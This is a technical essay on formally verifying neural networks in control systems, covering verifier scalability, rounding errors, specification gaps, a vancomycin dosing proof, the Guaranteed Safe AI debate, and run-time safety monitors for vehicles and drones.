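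The number of ReLUs that the bounds leave undecided is a better predictor of how hard a network is to verify. ReluSplitter, a program from George Mason University, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but has more undecided ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove. On a set of 120 problems that included both original and rewritten networks, the top two tools still solved every problem, while PyRAT solved 78%.

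This mildly strengthens the case for investment. The theorems rule out a tool that is always fast, but engineers only need one that works on the networks they build, and they can train those networks to be easier to verify.

### Larger networks and more memory

According to Kouvaros, Venus went from verifying networks with a few thousand nodes to verifying networks with millions in four years. The larger networks include Boeing vision systems that detect objects, assist with landing, and estimate position and orientation from an image. This is good evidence that tools from the Imperial programme can verify industrial perception networks. But the proofs cover only the networks, not how the aircraft responds to them, and Kouvaros still describes scalability as the main challenge for systems such as autonomous vehicles.

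Memory also limits these tools. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 nodes needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights, and a verifier must also store the bounds it computes. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two GPUs.

The first gives each GPU half of the calculation. On a test network, this cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To limit communication between the GPUs, however, the method uses interval arithmetic for some of the inner layers, which loosens the bounds, and the looseness compounds with depth. The bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly on a benchmark network of the shallowest type tested, but were off by as much as 792 on a network three times as deep. Those bounds were still sound, but would rarely be tight enough to prove anything.

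The second method divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer just before it is needed. The bounds are identical to those from one GPU, but peak memory falls by only 34% to 39% on wide networks, and every complete layer must still fit on one GPU. This method produced a complete proof for an image classifier from the 2024 competition. In the tests, however, the adjustable slopes took up most of the memory once branch-and-bound began, and dividing the weights does not reduce that memory.

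More hardware helps most when a network is too large to load, and much less when there are too many cases to check. If a verifier has to examine every on/off combination of the undecided ReLUs, doubling the number of GPUs lets it handle only one more undecided ReLU in the same time.

### Four kinds of size

People who say that verification does or doesn't scale often have different quantities in mind.

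| Kind of size | Why it adds work | What tools have managed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nodes in the network | more ReLUs that the bounds may leave undecided | a classifier with 138 million parameters, for selected images |
| Width of the input region | looser bounds, so more ReLUs are undecided | small changes to images; whole state spaces with up to six variables |
| Time steps | another copy of every network, and more sequences of actions | two aircraft for five seconds, from some starting heights |
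| Agents | more networks, and more joint actions at each step | two aircraft; up to four agents with small networks; any number in the guarding game |

Most of the best-known progress is in the first row. The advisers in the VerticalCAS study were far smaller than a modern image classifier, so network size alone cannot explain why VenMAS ran out of time.

**Width.** In the two-ReLU example, if x₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.25 and 0.25, both ReLUs are always on, so y equals 2x₁ and there are no cases to split. Many successful proofs about images rely on similarly narrow regions. In the 2026 competition, the MetaRoom problems concern a robot's camera that moves or turns slightly. The winner solved 99 of 100, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. At that width, covering one metre of forward motion would take about 50,000 separate proofs, not counting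 turns or sideways movement.

Training can make wide regions easier to verify, but it can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Two of Kaulen's six classifiers were trained for pixel changes four times as large as those used for another two. Verification timed out on only about 1% of images for the pair trained on larger changes, compared with 7% and 14% for the other pair. But the pair trained on larger changes classified only 57% and 58% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 84% and 85% for the other pair.

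Another approach describes an image by a few physical quantities instead of thousands of pixels. One benchmark joins a control network for a taxiing aircraft to a network that generates the camera image. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the rest of the scene. Several tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems. This approach is probably the most useful form of network verification for neural-symbolic agents, because the inputs include the quantities that the agent's actions change. The proofs apply only to images that the generator can produce.

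Verifying a closed loop over ten time steps is like verifying a network ten times as deep, so loose bounds compound much as they did when Vorobyov and Ilyushin split deep networks.

Progress here looks slower. ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition that includes a category for physical systems with neural-network controllers. In 2025, five tools attempted 12 problems. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) described the results as comparable to the previous year's, with two tools slightly faster. The tools also gave different results on two problems, because one tool modelled the systems differently from the rest. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 problems (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). The number of entrants is a crude measure, but VNN-COMP had three times as many tools in 2026.

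Some techniques do carry over. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, competes in both events. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) adapts linear bounds to check barrier functions, which define a set of states that a controller can keep the system within. The method can check larger networks than earlier solvers could, but the paper identifies the number of variables in the physical system as a separate bottleneck. The verifier divides the state space into small regions. With ten divisions per variable, six variables would produce a million regions and 20 would produce 10²⁰.

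Each extra agent, such as a vehicle, adds variables, so a method that handles thousands of variables would be a large advance. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) presents one for monotone systems, in which raising any variable now can never lower any variable at the next step.

In some road networks, more cars now never mean fewer cars later. If ten stretches of road in such a network each start with between 0 and 50 cars, there are about 10¹⁷ possible starting states, but a single simulation starting with 50 cars on every stretch gives an upper limit for all of them. Alavi and colleagues use the same idea to train a neural network as a barrier certificate and check it at a limited number of boundary points. Under mild conditions, the number of simulations grows only in proportion to the number of variables. They certified a network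 of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000.

The method also requires that if a state is unsafe, every state at least as high in all variables is unsafe too. Congestion meets this condition, but collision avoidance doesn't, because aircraft 50 feet apart in height are in danger and aircraft 200 feet apart are not. Programmed thresholds can also break monotonicity. With the two repaired cars, a starting gap of 5 stays at 5 but a gap of 6 shrinks to 2, so the larger starting gap ends up smaller than the other.

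Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, and they consider the loss of generality limited. I expect the loss to matter more for neural-symbolic agents than they suggest.

The larger system usually over-approximates the original. An adviser that switches abruptly from "climb" to "descend" would make the approximation loose, so a safe pair of aircraft could fail the check.

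Better network verifiers should still help with groups of agents, because every branch of a multi-agent question contains network calculations. Elena Botoeva, who worked on VenMAS, has since co-developed Bright, a GPU-based verifier that came seventh in the 2026 competition. Combining a verifier like Bright with the two-aircraft encoding might well settle some of the questions that timed out in 2020. The competition's new file format also allows a question to include several networks, or the same network more than once, which is necessary for any question about two advisers over several seconds. But neither change removes the growth in joint actions, and faster network checks alone would probably extend the horizon by seconds rather than minutes.

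### Foundation models

Foundation models are far too large for these proofs. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition use the same basic design as large language models, but have only two or three layers and correctly classify about 60% of images in a ten-category test. The winning tool could not settle 77 of the 200 problems, even though each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

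Transformers are hard to verify because of their design as well as their size. A transformer's attention mechanism multiplies together quantities that both depend on the input, so the network is not piecewise linear and VenMAS could handle it only by approximation. Two competing tools, NNV and n2v, offer a statistical method that scales better to large networks, but it gives only probabilistic guarantees.

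The competition's sentence-classification problems test whether tools can verify a small network that takes its input from a language model. One of the tasks is to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. The language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network, which has 128 ReLUs, classifies the list. For each test sentence, the researchers generated rewordings and drew a box around the resulting lists. Each of the 1,080 problems asked for a proof that the small network classifies everything in a box correctly, or a counterexample. The winner solved them all, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. The proofs don't cover the language model, which could still turn a user's new rewording into a list outside the box.

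## What a proof leaves out

Even a verifier that answered every question instantly could approve a dangerous system. Tolmach and Klaus point out in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a machine-checked proof establishes only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. The specification may omit a danger, or the model may misdescribe the world. The deployed network may also round numbers differently from the model, and the verifier may have a bug. If such gaps are common and hard to close, the third premise is much weaker, because engineers learn little from a proof about the wrong thing.

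### What counts as a pedestrian

Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian. Any short rule will be wrong about somebody in a costume, behind a pram or half hidden by a van. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Vehicle* that this makes their verification tool hard to apply to computer vision.

Most proofs about image networks show only that small changes to a known image do not alter the label the network gives it. They do not show that the label is correct. If the network labels a photograph of a pedestrian "lamp post", a proof can show that the network also labels every nearly identical photograph "lamp post".

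The permitted changes are also tiny. In the vision-transformer problems from the 2026 competition, each pixel could change by only one step on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. If a person in a dark coat moves one pixel sideways in front of a pale wall, the pixels at the edge of the coat might go from 50 to 200.

A specification can also be so badly written that every system satisfies it. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI system that had to translate the deliberately false claim "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into formal language. (The right answer is 45.) The system made x a whole number, but no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A braking specification would have the same defect if it applied only when two sensors gave readings they can never give together.

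The best way to handle the pedestrian problem is to state the requirement in physical terms, such as stopping at least a metre short of any person, rather than in terms of images. Engineers can then measure the error in the network's distance estimates and use it as an assumption in the proof.

### A measured bound on perception error

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng et al., 2025) obtains the error bound by conformal prediction, a statistical method that works whatever the shape of the error distribution. Suppose an engineer records the worst perception error in each of 99 runs, then makes one more run under the same conditions. The worst error in the new run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the recorded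 errors.

If the perception network is more accurate in some places than in others, a single error bound is looser than necessary where the network is accurate. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the system's states into regions and calculate a bound for each. With seven regions and an overall target of 95%, each bound has to hold with a probability of about 99.3%, because the chances of failure can add up. The tool Verisig then computes every state the system could reach with errors inside those bounds.

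The method was tested on Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must roll back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb another. One network estimated the car's position from a blurred image, the simulator supplied its exact velocity, and a second network controlled the car. Over 90 steps, the largest set of reachable states measured 0.939 with one bound for all states and 0.115 with a separate bound for each of seven regions. An earlier method, whose bounds vary with time instead of position, gave 0.225 and took about a fifth as long to compute.

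The proof guarantees that a new run has at least a 95% chance of staying inside the computed sets at all 90 steps. That probability is an average over random starts and random perception errors. If 4% of runs began in low sun and the network failed in every one of them, the guarantee could still hold. It also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, that the car keeps the same controller, and that the equations of motion are right. A retuned controller may take the car to places where the network is less accurate, so engineers would need new data. Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulation to reality for future work.

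A run that strays outside the sets may still be safe, but 95% is low for a car, and raising it requires more calibration runs. The method gives a finite bound only with at least M/α − 1 calibration runs, where M is the number of regions and α is the permitted chance of failure. With seven regions and a limit of one failure in a billion runs, that is about 7 billion calibration runs, much the same obstacle that statistical certificates face.

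### How much wind the model allows

Daggitt and colleagues verified a simple car that a network steers along a straight road 6 units wide in a crosswind. They proved that the car stays on the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25.

The network takes in the current sensor reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change c to the car's sideways velocity. The proof requires that |c + 2x − y| < 1.25 whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre of the road. If η stands for c + 2x − y, the car's velocity and the old wind speed cancel out of the equations of motion, and the car's next position is

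g − 2e₁ + e₀ + η,

where g is the latest shift in the wind, e₁ is the error in the current reading and e₀ is the error in the previous one. In the worst case these add up to just under 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, which is half the width of the road. The proof has no slack at all. If the wind can shift by 1.1, the car can leave the road, and the theorem is still correct. In the same way, the VerticalCAS proofs do not cover a pilot who ignores the advice, or a third aircraft.

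This example also shows how engineers can connect a proof about a network to a proof about the system around it. Daggitt and colleagues proved the part about the road and the wind in Agda, a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical arguments people write out step by step). Agda handles large networks poorly, and network verifiers cannot describe a road. Engineers also rescale a network's inputs, so the two tools use different numbers. Here, sensor readings between −3.25 and 3.25 become inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. An engineer who writes the condition separately for each tool might make a mistake in one version.

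Their tool, Vehicle, lets the engineer write the condition once, in physical units. It translates the condition for training the network, for a network verifier called Marabou, and for Agda. The complete proof has three steps:

1. Any controller that meets the condition keeps the car on the road, which Agda checks.
2. Any network that passes Marabou's queries meets the condition once its inputs are rescaled, which depends on Vehicle's translation.
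3. This particular network passes the queries, which Marabou checks.

Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the network file, so the proof stops working if somebody retrains the network without verifying it again.

The condition on the network is a contract of the kind that Zheng and colleagues recommend. The example weakens the fourth premise a little, because general-purpose tools can cover a program that is part network and part rules if something joins the tools reliably. But Daggitt and colleagues call their car a toy scenario, and Vehicle rejects conditions that alternate between "for every" and "there exists". Questions about strategy have that form, so an engineer would have to handle the alternation by hand in the proof assistant.

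In a multi-agent system, each agent's environment includes other agents' software, and a model of that software can be wrong too. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The model kept old votes that the real program overwrites. In tests, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code.

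Engineers can check a model of software against the program itself, either by running both on the same inputs or by proving that the two agree. Experts proved agreement for seL4, the core of an operating system with about 8,700 lines of code, although it took years. Engineers can't check a model of the wind this way, because they have no exact description of the wind to compare it with.

### Rounding

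VenMAS ran its solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and most network verifiers reason about exact real numbers. Deployed networks usually round after every operation. If the adviser gives "climb" and "descend" almost equal scores, a tiny error can switch its advice from one to the other, even though an error of a millionth of a foot in the aircraft's height is harmless in itself.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, a function some networks use in place of a ReLU. It computes x/(|x| + 1), so its output should never fall as x rises. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. The numbers this format can store are twice as far apart just above 16 as just below it, so adding 1 to the second input rounds the denominator up enough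 to lower the result.

Software verifiers take rounding into account because they analyse the program that runs. In October 2025, Manino and colleagues published a test of eight such verifiers on 912 short C programs with known answers, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. With 15 minutes per program, the verifiers gave, on average, a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest.

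CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, and its 121 wrong ones were all false alarms, which waste time but do not put a faulty system into use. PeSCo reported ten faulty programs as safe, which is a more dangerous error. On 296 problems about small control networks, CBMC solved 80 and the other seven tools solved none. Engineers can therefore verify large networks in idealised arithmetic, but so far only very small ones in the arithmetic computers actually use.

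Rounding may seldom change the answer. Manino and colleagues took 208 problems for which other verifiers had found counterexamples assuming exact arithmetic, ran those counterexamples on the C versions of the networks, and reproduced a failure in 206. This suggests that counterexamples usually survive rounding, but it does not test whether proofs do. Attackers can also search for inputs where rounding changes the answer, and researchers have already used rounding errors to defeat claims that a network was robust.

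One remedy is to prove a stronger result than the requirement, such as that two aircraft stay 101 feet apart when the requirement is 100. The engineer then has to show that rounding cannot use up the extra foot, which requires an exact description of the arithmetic. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides one and defines networks inside the proof assistant Lean. The same definition can run with exact numbers, with intervals, or with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. Using a single definition also guards against mistakes in exporting a network, which could lead engineers to verify a slightly different network from the one they deploy.

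The precisely modelled arithmetic is very slow. One stage of a search for a safe controller took about 1,212 seconds with it and 0.015 seconds in ordinary software, a factor of about 80,000. TorchLean can also run networks on graphics processors, but it assumes without proof that their results agree with its definitions.

### Bugs in the verifier

Manino and colleagues also help develop ESBMC, which gave the most correct verdicts of the tools that made no mistakes in the main test. When they ran older versions on the same programs, they found that the 2022 and 2023 versions reported safety proofs for far more programs than earlier versions had, often wrongly. The developers had made a mistake in an algorithm that extends proofs to any number of steps, and they noticed it only when they saw results from an earlier edition of the benchmark. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to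 zero. The 2025 version solved 231 problems but gave ten wrong verdicts. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114 problems.

A verifier can reduce this risk by producing a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a separate and much simpler program can check. The table of cases for the two-ReLU network in the previous section could serve as one. A checker would need to confirm that the three final cases cover every possibility and that y is at most 2 in each. It would not matter how the verifier chose the cases, or whether it had bugs elsewhere.

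TorchLean checks certificates in Lean and has so far completed six proofs on 30 problems about recognising handwritten digits. A faster outside program found strong enough bounds for 13, but those do not count as proofs until Lean has checked them. Even the six completed proofs rely on Lean's built-in arithmetic, which Lean's trusted core cannot check. Vehicle has no certificates yet, so Agda has to accept its result unchecked.

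### A proof about antibiotic doses

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, June 2026) applies these tools to a medical problem and shows all four gaps. The antibiotic vancomycin has a narrow safe range. Too little fails to cure the infection, and too much can damage the kidneys, which happened to 31.7% of patients in a clinical study the paper cites.

One team's network chooses a dose every 12 hours from the drug's concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden layers, with 128 and 64 ReLUs. The team proved that its doses never push the concentration above a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts.

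The model treats the body as a single container that absorbs each dose and then clears it. A dose D raises the concentration to a peak of κD, where κ is a constant that depends on the patient. If the concentration is c just before a dose, it is enough to require that

c + κD ≤ the safe limit.

For example, if the limit is 20 units, the concentration is 12, and every 100 milligrams adds 1 unit at its peak, the network may give up to 800 milligrams. The doses are far enough apart that each one peaks before the next, so the drug from earlier doses can only decline. The concentration therefore stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same condition applies again. Staying within the limit is an inductive invariant, like the one for the two repaired cars.

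The condition on the network is linear, so Marabou can check it. Rocq, another proof assistant, handles the exponential curves and the unlimited time.

| Claim | What supports it | What the team had to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If every dose meets the condition, the concentration never exceeds the limit | a proof in Rocq | that the model describes the patient |
| The network's doses always meet the condition | Marabou, using queries from Vehicle | that neither tool has a relevant bug, since Rocq accepts the result as an axiom |
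| The network that runs behaves like the one Marabou checked | no proof | that rounding makes no important difference |

The Rocq proof covers a whole range of patients, but Marabou has to check the network again for each patient's constants.

The team also found and worked around a flaw in the tools. Marabou cannot handle strict inequalities, and Vehicle replaced them with non-strict ones in a way that made the check unsound. A strict version of the condition avoids this, but it fails when the concentration is at the limit, because even a dose of zero leaves it there. The team used the strict version up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they required the network's dose to be smaller than a tiny amount that counts as zero.

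The theorem does not rule out giving too little of the drug. A network that gave almost none would meet the condition, and the patient might die of the infection. Sirman and colleagues trained their network on 50 simulated patients and did not evaluate how effective its treatment is, because they only wanted to show that a network could meet the condition.

The printed definition of total concentration is also incomplete, because it adds up the doses the network gives but leaves out any drug already in the blood when treatment starts. This looks easy to fix if the level of that drug is already falling, since the condition on the first dose leaves room for it. Still, the proof assistant had no way to detect the omission.

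The model may be the largest problem. It describes a drug that patients swallow, but doctors normally inject vancomycin into a vein to treat severe infections, because the gut absorbs very little of it. The model also assumes that the network receives the exact concentration of the drug in the blood, but blood tests have some error. If a test result is lower than the true concentration, the network could give too much of the drug.

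Sirman and colleagues write that training the network, finding the right condition and proving it sufficient take "a significant time investment". They expect this to limit the method's appeal in industry where no safety-critical property is at stake. They also expect later projects to need less work, since another oral drug would change only the constants. They hope to extend the Rocq proof to a much wider class of equations.

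### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

A similar argument about models has divided researchers who work on the safety of advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods that combine a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier. The methods are intended for both highly autonomous AI and systems in safety-critical settings.

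Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argues that physical models are too crude, and data about starting conditions too scarce, to support strong guarantees. One disputed example is a machine that makes DNA, with a proof that it cannot make a dangerous virus. Dickson thinks predicting whether a virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared what such proposals demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

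Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be useful without being exact. An over-approximation is enough, such as a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. For the virus, Ammann suggests checking whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

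Steve Omohundro, another co-author, commented that the DNA machine could reject any sequence not on an approved list. The proof would then be about the machine and not about human biology. This makes the proof easier, but it leaves out the hardest judgement, because a biosafety board would still have to decide which sequences are safe.

One commenter, who had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper was drafted, called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The commenter also said that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection is weak because a proof about the car in the crosswind assumes the wind never shifts by more than 1, and a monitor can check that assumption while the car is moving.

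The first objection is stronger, as the example of pedestrians shows. A cautious model might assume that a person 2 metres from a car's path could step towards it at any moment at 2 metres per second, and so be in front of the car after one second. If the car reacts instantly and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the threshold in Uber's software, it is guaranteed to stop in time only at speeds up to 7 metres per second, about 16 mph. If the model also allows for people who run at 5 metres per second, the limit falls to about 6 mph. These guarantees are meaningful, but few passengers would accept such low speeds on an ordinary city street. A less cautious model would permit higher speeds by assuming that people usually stay on the pavement, but its guarantee would not hold when somebody stepped into the road.

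Ammann lists autonomous vehicles among the present or near-term uses of the approach, but says it suits well-understood systems better than problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, two aircraft at altitude are a much better subject than a car in a city. Their motion follows well-known equations, and there are physical limits on how hard they can climb or descend.

ARIA, a British public research funder, backed a programme under Dalrymple that set out to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees in real physical systems. In an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple described widening the programme's mathematical toolkit beyond the control of such systems to include software, hardware and multi-agent systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applications part of the programme has since moved its main focus to cybersecurity. This suggests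 that even the approach's supporters see better early prospects in software, where what they want to verify is already written in a formal language. It does not show that physical guarantees are out of reach.

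## Run-time safeguards and designs that need less proof

Engineers can avoid the gaps between a proof and the real system by proving less. With run-time assurance, they can leave the neural network unverified and verify only a small monitor and a simple fallback. If this works, the fifth premise is in doubt, because much of the safety would come from short programs that ordinary verification tools can already handle.

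### Simple code behind complex code

Run-time assurance often follows the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes the architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Suppose a new program sorts lists quickly, but nobody has proved it correct. A checker tests whether each output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the output fails the check or takes too long, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts a saved copy of the list. The combination always gives the right answer, however many bugs the new program has.

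A bad sort does no harm because the saved copy is still there. A car that has driven too close to a wall can't start again, so the monitor has to check each action before the car takes it:

1. The complex controller, which may contain neural networks of any size, proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out which states that action could lead to before the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the car safe from all of those states, the action goes ahead.
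4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control.
5. The complex controller regains control once the car is well clear of danger.

The fallback's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the system safe. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that safe switching depends on how engineers characterise this region. If they draw it too large, the fallback takes over too late, and if they draw it too small, the fallback keeps interrupting a car that was in no danger.

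### How early a car must brake

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback is to brake at 5 metres per second squared. Stopping from speed v at braking rate b takes v²/(2b) metres, which is 40 metres here.

But the monitor runs only once every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes need another 0.2 seconds to take hold. If the monitor lets the network continue, the car may not start braking for 0.3 seconds. In that time the network might accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared, so the car could travel 6.1 metres and reach 20.6 metres per second. It would then need 42.4 metres to stop, so the monitor can let the network continue only if the gap is at least 48.5 metres. A monitor that ignored the delays and let the network continue with a gap of 40 metres could allow a crash at 9 metres per second, about 21 mph.

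If the gap is large enough at one check, the car can still stop in time when the monitor orders braking at the next check. This condition is an inductive invariant, so the proof covers unlimited time. It also covers any network that cannot make the car accelerate faster than the stated limit, including networks far too large for today's verifiers.

The monitor's weak point is its assumption about braking. If the road is icy and the car can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, a car that needed all of its 48.5 metres would hit the obstacle at 16 metres per second. A monitor that always assumed ice would require a gap of 112 metres and intervene constantly in ordinary traffic. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) considers a car that moves from dry asphalt onto a slippery patch, and suggests that the monitor might switch to the fallback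 while the system is unsure which surface it is on, but the fallback would still depend on the same tyres for grip.

A second fallback, such as steering, can make the recoverable region larger. A car that accelerates sideways at 4 metres per second squared moves 2 metres across in one second, while travelling about 20 metres forward. It could therefore steer around a narrow obstacle 30 metres away, which is too close for it to stop. The monitor then has to check whether the next lane is empty, which makes it less simple.

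Engineers also have to decide when to give control back to the network. In this example, braking soon makes the gap large enough again, but if the network regained control at once, it could accelerate and trigger the brakes a moment later. Requiring some extra distance first prevents this rapid switching, known as chattering.

### Shields and contracts

A shield blocks or changes individual actions but leaves the complex controller in charge. If the car holds a steady speed for the next 0.3 seconds, it travels 6 metres and then needs another 40 to stop, for a total of 46. At a gap of 47 metres, a shield could forbid acceleration but allow a steady speed, whereas the switching rule would have applied the brakes. Zheng and colleagues suggest using a shield for small violations and switching to the fallback when the assumptions behind the controller fail.

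If a system has finitely many states, engineers can compute a shield in advance. They start with the set of unsafe states and add every state from which no action is sure to stay out of the set, repeating this until there is nothing left to add. In each remaining state, the shield permits only actions that cannot lead into the set, whatever the other agents do.

This resembles the strategic question ⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe, but the calculation does not need the agent's own network. It can also leave out the other agents' networks by assuming that those agents might do anything physically possible, which makes the calculation easier but the shield more restrictive. VenMAS, by contrast, included the second aircraft's adviser, so it could rule out manoeuvres that the second pilot's rules would never permit.

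The monitor also needs to know the gap, which it gets from perception. The car's designers could make this dependence explicit in assume-guarantee contracts, such as these:

| Part | Assumes | Guarantees | Likely evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | daylight and clean sensors | a distance within 2 metres of the true one and at most 0.1 seconds old | tests and a statistical bound |
| Brakes | a dry road | braking at 5 metres per second squared within 0.2 seconds | track tests |
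| Monitor | the other two guarantees | the car can always stop before a stationary obstacle | a proof |

At 20 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 2 metres in 0.1 seconds, so the monitor must add 2 metres for the age of the measurement. It must add another 2 metres for measurement error, which brings the required reported gap to 52.5 metres. The three contracts together show that the car will not hit a stationary obstacle on a dry road in daylight. If perception meets its guarantee on only 95% of runs, the proof about the monitor does not guarantee safety in the other 5%.

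Contracts also reduce the work of updating a system. If the company retrains the perception network, it has to show only that the new network meets the same perception contract. Zheng and colleagues would also require perception to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail, so that the monitor does not treat a guess as a measurement.

### Choosing what to prove

In an October 2026 agenda that grew out of a research seminar, Zheng and 13 co-authors propose moving most formal verification work to places like these. They argue that trying to prove a foundation model correct in general makes little sense, because such models are large, random and open-ended, and because safety depends on how a system's parts interact. They recommend instead choosing parts whose correct behaviour can be stated precisely and checked independently, such as contracts, small guardrail programs, and code written by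 a language model.

They also include the translation from a network's output into symbols. A drone's perception system might report that a landing site is probably flat. If the software records this as "flat", it can apply its rules correctly and still land the drone on a slope.

The agenda has four stages. Researchers would begin with tasks where a program can check the answer, then work out how to combine evidence about separate parts into a claim about the whole system. Next, they would certify complete systems together with their monitors and fallbacks, and only then expand direct verification of foundation models, starting with small guardrail models. Verifying an unrestricted general-purpose model remains a "grand challenge", but the authors do not think deployment should wait for it.

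Zheng and colleagues present this as a plan and report no experiments of their own. They acknowledge that some properties cannot be turned into monitors, because checking them would require knowing future behaviour or hidden facts, or would take too long. They also want to keep network verifiers, which they consider realistic for the network sizes common in control and perception.

### A drone that follows a behaviour tree

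Zheng and colleagues give neuro-symbolic behaviour trees as an example of a design that is easier to check. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that a robot runs through from the top each time it receives a signal. Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) let some of the steps call a neural network in *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification*.

In the main example, a drone flies across a grid with obstacles. At each signal, the tree first checks whether the drone has reached its target or the network has found no route to it. In either case, the tree requests a new target. Otherwise, the network takes the positions of the drone and the target and outputs up, down, left, right or no movement.

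Their tool, BehaVerify, translates the tree for a model checker called nuXmv. It can either reproduce the network's arithmetic or run the network on every possible input beforehand and store the answers in a table. On a small grid, with a network of 300 neurons, checking that the drone never enters an obstacle took 153 seconds with the arithmetic and 0.07 seconds with the table. The tables also made harder examples possible:

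| Question | Inputs to each network | Time to build and check the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the drone always avoid obstacles on a large grid? | 6,250,000 | proved in 29 seconds |
| Does it always reach a reachable target there? | 6,250,000 | stopped after an hour |
| Do five aircraft-advice networks give the expected turns in a small region? | 16,524 | settled in 5 seconds |
| The same in a larger region | 109,989 | settled in 33 seconds |
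| The same in the largest region | 456,775 | stopped after 10 minutes of checking |
| Are two aircraft at least 200 feet apart at every check? | heavily rounded | proved in 49 seconds |

A table makes the network's size irrelevant to the model checker, but it works only for a limited number of separate inputs. If the large grid has 50 squares on each side, the drone and its target have 2,500² combined positions, which gives the 6.25 million inputs. A second drone with its own target would raise the number to 39 trillion.

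This kind of rounding could hide a collision in the aircraft result, because the model checks the separation only once every six seconds. In that time, two aircraft approaching head-on at 500 and 700 feet per second close 7,200 feet. Serbinowska and colleagues say that this model cannot support a claim that the real advice system is correct.

They suggest using specialised verifiers to prove a contract for each network, then giving nuXmv only the contracts. That would avoid the enormous tables, but a design meant to need less proof would then depend on better network verifiers.

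nuXmv checked drones with deliberately imperfect networks and found one that flew into an obstacle and another that got stuck and never reached its target. A collision monitor could have stopped the first drone but would not have responded to the second getting stuck. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that run-time safeguards mainly prevent immediate dangers such as collisions, and do not check whether a vehicle can still finish its task within its remaining budget.

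### When the safeguard fails too

If a monitor gets its list of objects from the same network as the main controller, neither can respond to a pedestrian the network misses. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that relied on the car's predictions would have been just as wrong about where the woman was going.

Giving the monitor its own perception system helps, but less than it would if the two systems' errors were independent. Suppose each system misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss one obstacle in 100 million. But if fog or glare makes the monitor miss just 1% of the obstacles that the main system misses, both miss one in a million, which is 100 times as many.

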